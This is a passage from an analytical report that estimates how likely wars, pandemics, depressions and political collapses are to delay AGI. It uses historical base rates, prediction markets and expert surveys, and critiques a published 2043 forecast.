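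They found that severe epidemics are not much rarer than moderate ones. Among the worst epidemics, one twice as intense as another is only about 40% less likely. This pattern held for many diseases over three and a half centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. To estimate today's risk, they therefore combined this pattern of intensities with the number of epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019.

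By this method, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once in 400 years, a 0.25% chance each year. Around 1918, when new epidemics were more frequent, the rate was once in 91 years. An epidemic as intense as COVID-19 happens about once in 59 years, a 1.7% chance each year.

The COVID-19 figure uses reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about three times as many deaths in total. With that estimate, the same method would make such an epidemic rarer, at roughly once in 110 years.

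In Marani and colleagues' paper, 38% is the chance of experiencing, over a 100-year lifetime, a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other precautions. They assumed that such a pandemic would kill eight times as many people as COVID-19 did and come once in 209 years. The figure is often misreported, as when Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* says that someone born in 2000 had about a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 by 2021.

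Other estimates are higher. In 2021 the modelling firm Metabiota put the risk of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2.5 to 3.3% a year, using computer simulations of outbreaks instead of extrapolating from the historical record.

It is hard to know how well a record that ends in 1945 applies today. Doctors can now treat many of the diseases in it, but people travel far more and come into contact with new animal viruses. Marani and colleagues estimate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur once every 127 years. The estimated fall in risk since 1918 is also uncertain, because it relies on comparing epidemic counts from periods with very different record-keeping.

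The method is least reliable for disasters worse than any on record. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and concluded that one should occur at least once in 12,000 years. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their data, killed about 2% of people.

### Depressions

*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) is the main source on depressions. It looks for falls of at least 10%, measured from the peak to the lowest point, in output per person in 36 countries and in consumer spending per person in 24, up to 2006. It finds 152 falls in output and 95 in consumer spending. The average fall was a little over 20% and took about three and a half years.

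The yearly risk of a fall is the number of falls divided by the number of years in which a country was not already in one. For output, that is 152 divided by 4,123, or 3.7%. The result depends heavily on how large a fall has to be to count.

| Size of fall | Falls in output | Yearly risk for one country, output | Yearly risk for one country, consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 152 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
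| 15% or more | 83 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 20% or more | 54 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 30% or more | 24 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 40% or more | 14 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

American output per person fell by 29% in the Great Depression, which just misses the 30% row.

Not every fall in output is a depression in the ordinary sense. American output fell by 16% after the Second World War because the government stopped buying weapons, but consumer spending hardly changed. In Britain, consumer spending fell by 17% in each world war while output rose slightly.

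The United States had only one fall of 20% or more between 1870 and 2006, which would give it a risk of about 0.7% a year. Barro and Ursúa think the international rate is a better guide, because a single country has so few crises that its own rate depends mostly on luck. The international rate may even be slightly too low, since their data leave out Russia.

Large falls in output have been much rarer in rich countries since the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa found only six falls of 10% or more among 21 of these countries, a rate of less than 0.5% per country per year. Greece then lost about a quarter of its output after 2008, so deep depressions can still happen in rich countries.

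The likelihood of a depression also seems to fall faster with severity than the likelihood of a war does. *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* cites a study of disasters in up to 36 countries that implies that a fall to a quarter of normal output is about 16 times less likely than a fall to half of normal output. By Clauset's estimate, quadrupling the number of deaths in a large war only about halves its likelihood.

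Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimate in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* that in the average disaster, consumer spending falls by about 30% over six years, then regains roughly half of that loss.

### Collapses and purges

The base rate for political collapse is the least reliable because there are so few cases. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States were the leading scientific powers for most of the period since 1900, which gives about 630 country-years. The two clearest cases are Germany's dismissal of its scientists in 1933 and the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991. Two cases in 630 country-years is about 0.3% a year for each country.

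A broader list would add the Russian Revolution of 1917, Stalin's purges of 1937 and 1938, the German occupation of France in 1940 and Germany's defeat in 1945. That would triple the rate to about 1%. China's Cultural Revolution isn't on either list, because China was not yet a leading scientific power, but a repeat today would count.

Even if everyone agreed on the narrow list, two cases would be consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.1% a year. The cases are also very different from the United States today, since none of them was an old democracy that collapsed from within. The American federal government has survived since 1789, including through a civil war, but this is weak evidence of safety because a government with a 1% risk of collapse every year would still have about a 9% chance of lasting that long.

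### The risks side by side

The table applies the formula to each of these rates. The last four rows are risks for a single country, while the others are for the whole world.

| Event | Yearly risk | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General war among great powers, at two per century | 2% | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| War with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War | 0.6% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
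| Pandemic as intense as COVID-19, by reported deaths | 1.7% | 5% | 16% | 29% |
| Pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Fall in output per person of 10% or more | 3.7% | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| Fall in output per person of 20% or more | 1.2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| Fall in output per person of 30% or more | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Collapse or purge in a leading scientific power, narrow list | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

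These are not the chances of derailing AI. COVID-19 did little to slow it, and a depression in Portugal would hardly matter.

The combined risk covers four events: a general war, a pandemic like that of 1918, a fall of at least 20% in American output, and a collapse or purge in one leading scientific power. If they were independent, the chance of avoiding all four in a given year would be 0.98 × 0.9975 × 0.988 × 0.997, or about 96.3%. The chance of at least one would be 11% over 3 years, 31% over 10 years and 53% over 20 years. If the annual chance of war is Clauset's 0.6% instead of 2%, these figures fall to 7%, 21% and 38%.

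### Disasters that come together

One of these events can make others more likely. The First World War led to the Russian Revolution and helped spread the 1918 influenza, and a worldwide slump followed in 1920 and 1921. The Great Depression helped bring Hitler to power, and he dismissed Germany's Jewish scientists and started the Second World War.

Large falls in economic output cluster in the same way. Of the 169 that Barro and Ursúa list for a wider group of 39 countries, 74 came during the two world wars and the Great Depression. In a later count of 158 depressions, quoted by Marketplace (2009), they attributed 13 to the 1918 influenza. Another study by Barro, quoted in The American Prospect, found that war was involved in 45% of the 58 depressions that coincided with a stock-market crash.

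When disasters cluster like this, a decade is more likely to have none. In the extreme case, pandemics, depressions and collapses would happen only during general wars, and the combined ten-year risk would be the 18% for war alone. With Clauset's lower rate for war, the largest single risk would be a deep American depression, and the combined risk in the extreme case would be 11%. The true figure should lie between this 11 to 18% and the 21 to 31% for independent events.

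But a decade with one disaster would be more likely to have others, and their effects could add up. After a war over Taiwan, for example, chipmakers might have to rebuild their fabs during a depression, when few investors could pay for them.

### What has changed since the records began

Nearly all the general wars behind the 2% figure took place before nuclear weapons existed. Nuclear deterrence has probably made such wars rarer, but the next one could be far worse than any before it. Deterrence could also become less stable. For most of the time since 1945, only the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had very large arsenals. China is now building one too, and nobody has experience of deterrence between three such powers.

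Pandemics could also have new causes. A fairly mild influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Someone who deliberately engineered a virus might make it both deadlier and more contagious than natural ones. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic that way, so we can't use past cases to estimate how often it would happen.

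Historical rates also average over calm and dangerous years. The risk of a general war was far above 2% in July 1914, when the European powers were already preparing to fight. Tension over Taiwan could likewise put today's risk well above the average, and forecasters can account for that in their estimates.

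## How likely do forecasters think derailment is?

Very few people have published a probability that an outside crisis will derail AI development. The most detailed estimate, from 2023, gives a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression would delay AGI past 2043 if it were otherwise on course to arrive by then. That is probably too high, because it assumes longer delays than most of these crises would cause. For someone who expects AGI in about five years, the same yearly risk adds up to about 12%. Most other AI forecasters either assume that nothing goes badly wrong or don't mention the subject.

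### The 2043 estimate

The 40% comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI". They listed ten conditions that would all have to be met by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%.

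Three of the ten estimates cover wars, pandemics and depressions. The table splits pandemics into natural and engineered ones, as they did.

| Crisis | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then delays AGI past the date | Chance of derailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Natural pandemic like that of 1918 | 18% | 28% (implied) | 5% |
| Severe engineered pandemic | 2 to 6% | not given | 5% |
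| Depression | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The chance of avoiding derailment by either kind of pandemic is about 90%. The chance of avoiding it from all causes is therefore 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. Removing all of these risks would raise the headline result only from 0.4% to 0.67%.

Most of the risk of war comes from Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan that killed at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, that is 36% over 15 years. The five years have now passed without such a conflict, which was the likely outcome under a 14% forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards roughly 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised the total to 40% because they think progress towards AGI makes war more likely. They describe this increase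 as substantial, but independent risks of 30% and 10% already combine to 37%, so it adds only three percentage points.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for natural pandemics looks too high. They assume a 1% chance each year of a pandemic like that of 1918, which makes 18% over 20 years. Marani and colleagues' estimate for today's conditions is 0.25% a year, which makes 5%. Among the forecasts they collected, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give a 66.8% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within 20 years, at about 2% a year, but 66.8% is the chance of *avoiding* one at that rate. This mistake doesn't seem to have affected their final numbers.

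The engineered pandemic figure is odd in another way. Their summary gives a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 1% of humanity, yet a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic delays AGI past 2043. They had raised the chance of a delay because better AI might help people make dangerous viruses, but they didn't raise the chance of the pandemic to match.

Their estimate for depressions may be too low. They count one depression in about 200 years of American history. The international record suggests about a 21% chance over 20 years that a country's output falls by a fifth or more, which is twice their figure.

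### Would a delay of a few years be enough?

The 75% in the table affects the result more than any of these corrections. It depends on how much time the forecast leaves between AGI's expected arrival and the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably do so in the last five years of that period, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline.

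If AGI is equally likely to be due in each of those five years and a war comes first, a one-year delay would push AGI past the deadline 20% of the time, and a three-year delay 60% of the time. Reaching 75% would require an average delay of almost four years. A war over Taiwan would more plausibly delay AGI by about one year, or two to three if it destroyed the fabs. Replacing 75% with 20 to 60%, and keeping the other numbers unchanged, lowers the total chance of derailment from 40% to between 21 and 35%.

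One reader objected that they put too much weight on TSMC, since Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind. They replied that AGI would still be possible without TSMC, but would probably come a few years later, because Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Samsung's process and then compete with all of TSMC's other customers for space in new fabs. They thought a delay of this length might have a 50–50 chance of pushing AGI past 2043. Using 50% instead of 75% for every severe war would cut the risk of derailment by war from 30% to 20%.

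One critic had a more basic objection to the multiplication itself, which treats each obstacle as either stopping AGI or not. The critic pointed out that a war makes AGI harder rather than impossible, as expensive chips or slow algorithms do, and that good luck with one obstacle can make up for bad luck with another.

They answered that their figures were the odds of avoiding wars that delay AGI beyond 2043, given success at everything else, not the odds of avoiding wars altogether. The critic then said that 0.70 was just the ratio of a person's forecast after thinking about war to their forecast before. On that reading, a fair list should also include surprises that might bring AGI closer.

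The critic is right about what the number means, and this makes it more useful, because anyone whose forecast ignores war can multiply it by a factor of this kind. But the factor depends on the rest of the forecast. If AI research goes faster than expected, the slack grows and a war matters less. Delays also add up. With three years of slack, a two-year delay from either a war or a depression wouldn't derail the forecast, but both delays together would.

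Near the end of the exchange, they suggested that the main disagreement was about how quickly AI would speed up its own development, and the critic agreed that it probably was. If AI does so quickly, their probabilities for the separate steps are too low, and the steps depend on each other more than they assumed. By late 2026 the evidence had shifted somewhat in the critic's favour, since Cunningham and colleagues found that AI was already raising research productivity, though not yet by enough to sustain an acceleration.

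### If AGI is closer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to substantially reduce their derailment figures. At a constant rate, a 40% risk over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, because 0.6^(1/20) is about 0.975.

| Years until AGI would arrive | Chance of derailment at the same yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 40% |

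This corrects only for the time a crisis has to strike, and assumes that every forecast leaves the same time between AGI's expected arrival and the deadline. If someone expects AGI in 2030 but is asked only whether it will arrive by 2043, the risk of derailment is far lower than the table suggests.

The yearly rate may not be constant either. China's leaders might see the next few years as their best chance to take Taiwan. If so, more of the risk comes early, and 12% over five years is too low.

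### What other forecasts assume

The survey of AI researchers that gave 2047 as its middle date excluded large crises from its main question. AI Impacts, which ran the survey and combined 1,714 answers to this question, reports that respondents had to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) attaches the same condition to the 2047 date, "if science continues undisrupted".

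The instruction doesn't define "major". One researcher might have ignored only a nuclear war, while another also ignored recessions and new regulations. Some probably didn't think about the instruction at all. Still, removing the assumption wouldn't change the date much. The historical rates of large crises add up to roughly 2.4 to 3.7% a year. If such an event typically delays AI by a year and a half, the average delay by 2047 is about one year. This leaves out a full nuclear war, which could cause a much longer halt. A year is small compared with the disagreement among the researchers, whose combined answers also gave a 10% chance of reaching the same milestone by 2027.

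The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, puts a different condition on its forecasts. In its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job. If most of the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

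The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so combining their two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. Their 20% chance of no AGI this century covers every reason it might not arrive, such as a catastrophe that ends AI research for good. The dates can still include delays from wars and depressions that don't push AGI past 2100.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts from a mathematical model alongside "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust the model's dates for whatever the forecasters think it leaves out. The adjusted forecasts should include the chance of war, but one online post pointed out that they didn't mention the possibility of conflict, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters allowed for it.

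The post argues that AI forecasters should account for a possible war over Taiwan. It claims that most of them assume any war between the United States and China would be about AI, but China might well attack for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. When people expected an AI takeoff in 2027, an unrelated war was unlikely to come first. Some forecasts are now in the 2030s, which overlaps with the period when such a war might happen. According to the post, forecasters can leave a war out of their models, but they should say so clearly and estimate how likely one is.

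That request is sensible and would take little effort to meet, but the post may overstate how late the forecasts are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, objected to being counted among people who now expect takeoff in the 2030s, and the author corrected the text. Even a forecaster whose middle estimate is 2031 gives AGI a good chance of arriving earlier, which would leave less time for a war to start.

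### Taiwan

Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan differ widely, even when made within weeks of each other. On Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so its price is a rough probability. In January 2026 traders put the chance that China would invade that year at 13%, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). By May the figure was 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). Most of that fall reflects the passing of time, because at a constant rate a 13% risk for the whole year would leave about 9% for the months from May onwards.

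TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reports that in June 2026 traders gave a 15.5% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, or about 10% a year. This is the newest price for a longer period.

Prices like this tend to be too high for unlikely events. Someone betting against an invasion has to pay 84.5 cents and wait a year and a half to collect a dollar. If the same money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a trader would refuse the bet unless they thought the chance of an invasion was below about 10%. The price could therefore stay at 15.5% even if traders believe the true figure is nearer 10%, or about 7% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a similar point about interest rates in 2023, and added that one careless or dishonest trader can easily distort the price of an unlikely event.

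Forecasters who weren't betting money gave a much lower figure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a December 2025 consensus of a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the following six months. That is about 2% a year, even though it includes blockades, which the Polymarket contracts don't mention. Over five years, 2% a year comes to about 10%, and 7% a year to about 30%.

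American officials also seem fairly calm. Improve the News quotes a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed date for unification. Strom (2026), in *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term*, quotes an October Reuters report that officials now think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. They cited the disruption from President Xi's purge of the army and China's interest in waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election. Both reasons suggest that China would delay an invasion, so they lower the risk much more for someone who expects AGI in 2028 than for someone who expects it in 2035.

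Nuclear experts were more worried. In a study published in 2024, their median estimate was a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030. Traders on a play-money market quoted in the online post gave a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030. Recent forecasts of a blockade by itself are scarce. In May 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one at 35% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, slightly higher than their figures for an invasion.

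Opinion surveys can sound more alarming than any of these. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of 447 geostrategists surveyed in November and December 2025 expected another world war within ten years (dates from Atlantic Council, *The Global Foresight 2036 survey*, 2026). Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) adds that 70% predicted conflict with Taiwan, up from 65% a year earlier. But the share of people who expect a war isn't the probability of one. If the 40% each thought a world war was 60% likely and everyone else thought it was 10% likely, the average forecast would be 30%. Other assumptions would give very different averages.

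### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Forecasters give much lower odds to catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity. The 2024 study of nuclear risk asked experts and superforecasters how likely a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people was by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The experts thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk and violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it.

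Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers by about the same date at 10%. They thought such a war would have a 70% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, which makes the chance of derailment by nuclear war 7%. They had read many forecasts made during the tense autumn of 2022, when estimates of imminent nuclear war ranged from 1.6% to 17%. The periods those forecasts covered have since passed without a nuclear explosion, which is some evidence against the highest estimates.

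A threshold of 10 million deaths isn't a very good measure of whether a war would derail AI development, because that would depend more on what the weapons hit than on how many people they killed.

The forecasts for engineered pandemics are older and the definitions vary even more:

| Event | Forecast made | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic kills more than 1 million people by 2100 | 2008 | 30% |
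| Engineered pandemic kills more than 1 billion people by 2100 | 2008 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic kills at least 1% of people by 2050 | 2022 | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic causes extinction or destroys humanity's long-term potential within 100 years | 2020 | 3% |

The third row is the most relevant to AI because it covers a pandemic at least half as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The estimate comes from about 30 superforecasters and experts on Sanders's team in a forecasting tournament, so it isn't independent of his. At a constant rate, it implies a chance of roughly 0.1% a year. The last row, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is hard to reconcile with the third. If there is a 3% chance of extinction within 100 years, the chance of a much smaller pandemic by 2050 should be far higher than 3%.

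### Does AI progress make a crisis more likely?

A country might attack out of fear of a rival's AI, as Rendall and colleagues also warn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add an economic motive, since Russia's leader might expect American AGI to make Russian exports worthless. Such an attack is plausible, but nobody has seen one happen, and AI has not obviously increased the danger over Taiwan so far. Although AI advanced very quickly in 2026, American officials became less worried that China would invade Taiwan in the next year or so, citing the Chinese army and Taiwanese politics.

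The argument is more concrete for engineered pandemics, because AI can give people practical help in creating them. In a 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI systems could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems. An epidemic that size would be far smaller than COVID-19 and would hardly affect AI development. But if the risk of much larger epidemics also rose fivefold, the tournament's figure of 0.1% a year would become 0.5%, or about 2.5% over five years.

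For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance in a scenario of slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant. This rose to 10% in a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people across mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

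That leaves about 5% for all other causes in the rapid scenario. The published results don't give a total for slow progress, but the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the risk in that scenario to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This is only an approximation, because medians can't be combined exactly this way. Still, the experts don't seem to think that rapid AI progress makes catastrophes *without* AI much more likely. But they may have counted a war or pandemic that AI helped to cause as an AI catastrophe. Some wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

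Timing matters more for derailment, because in the rapid scenario AI has already reached human level by 2030, and a catastrophe after that can't delay its arrival. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. If these experts are right, most of the danger from fast progress comes too late to derail AGI. The institute didn't ask about smaller crises, such as a blockade of Taiwan, which could follow a different pattern.

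### Removing the condition from a timeline

People often adjust a forecast that assumes no crisis by multiplying it by the chance that no crisis happens before the deadline. This lowers the forecast too much, because it counts crises that happen after AGI has arrived and assumes that any delay would push AGI past the deadline.

A better method is to consider each possible arrival year separately. Let *f*(*m*) be the chance that AGI would arrive in year *m* without a crisis, and let *D*(*m*) be the chance that a crisis strikes before *m* and causes a delay longer than *T* − *m*, the slack before the deadline *T*. The chance of AGI by *T* is then the sum of *f*(*m*) × (1 − *D*(*m*)) over all years *m* up to *T*.

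Suppose that without a crisis, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving at the end of each year from 2027 to 2036. The chance of AGI by the end of 2033 is then 70%. A 3% yearly risk of a crisis that causes a two-year delay would lower this to about 66%. There is a 50% chance that AGI was due by the end of 2031, in which case it would still arrive by the end of 2033 despite the delay. If it was due at the end of 2032 or 2033, it would arrive in time only if six or seven years passed without a crisis. The chances of that are 0.97^6 and 0.97^7, or 83% and 81%, so these two years add 8.3 and 8.1 percentage points to the 50%.

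| What a crisis does | Chance of AGI by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|
| No crises | 70% |
| Two-year delay | 66% |
| Five-year delay | 63% |
| Permanent halt | 62% |
| Simple multiplication, 70% × 0.97^7 | 57% |

Even if every crisis stopped AI development forever, the chance of AGI would fall only to 62%, because AGI would often arrive before the crisis. The table leaves out the small chance of two crises.

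The risk of a crisis delays the median date of a forecast by roughly the yearly risk times the number of years times the length of the delay. In this example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 without a crisis. A 3% yearly risk over five years, with a two-year delay, gives 0.03 × 5 × 2, or 0.3 years, which is close to the full calculation's result of about three months. The approximation works when delays are short compared with the uncertainty about when AGI would arrive without a crisis, so it isn't suitable for a nuclear war that stops AI for decades.

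### Counting each risk once

Deducting a risk from a forecast that already includes it counts the risk twice. The researchers' 2047 date assumes no major disruption, so it is fair to deduct for the risk of one. An all-things-considered forecast should already include that risk, as should the price in a betting market on when AGI will arrive. For the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, multiplying by the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 already allows for permanent halts.

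The growth of AI compute since 2020 already reflects any slowdown from COVID-19, a chip shortage and several wars. A forecast that extends this growth into the 2030s therefore allows for setbacks of about that size, and needs to be lowered only for larger ones.

Risks can also overlap. A war over Taiwan might become a war between great powers, turn nuclear and cause a depression, so adding up the published odds for all four would count that war four times. It is safer to estimate the total delay from the war and everything it might cause, then add only the delay from depressions and nuclear wars that begin in some other way.

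A well-informed market's estimate of the chance of war already includes the effect of AI. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the chance of war is 30% with fast progress and 10% with slow progress. The market would then put the chance of war at 20%. A forecaster who raises that 20% for every future, because AI makes war more likely, counts the effect twice. The 30% applies only if AI advances quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reasonably use a raised figure because each of their steps assumes that AGI is on course, but it would be wrong to apply their 40% to slow progress as well.

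This also means that a forecast of AGI "if there is no war" differs from a forecast of AGI if somebody prevented a war. In the example, peace is more common when AI progress is slow, so learning that there was no war would lower the chance of fast progress from 50% to about 44%, even though peace does not slow AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.
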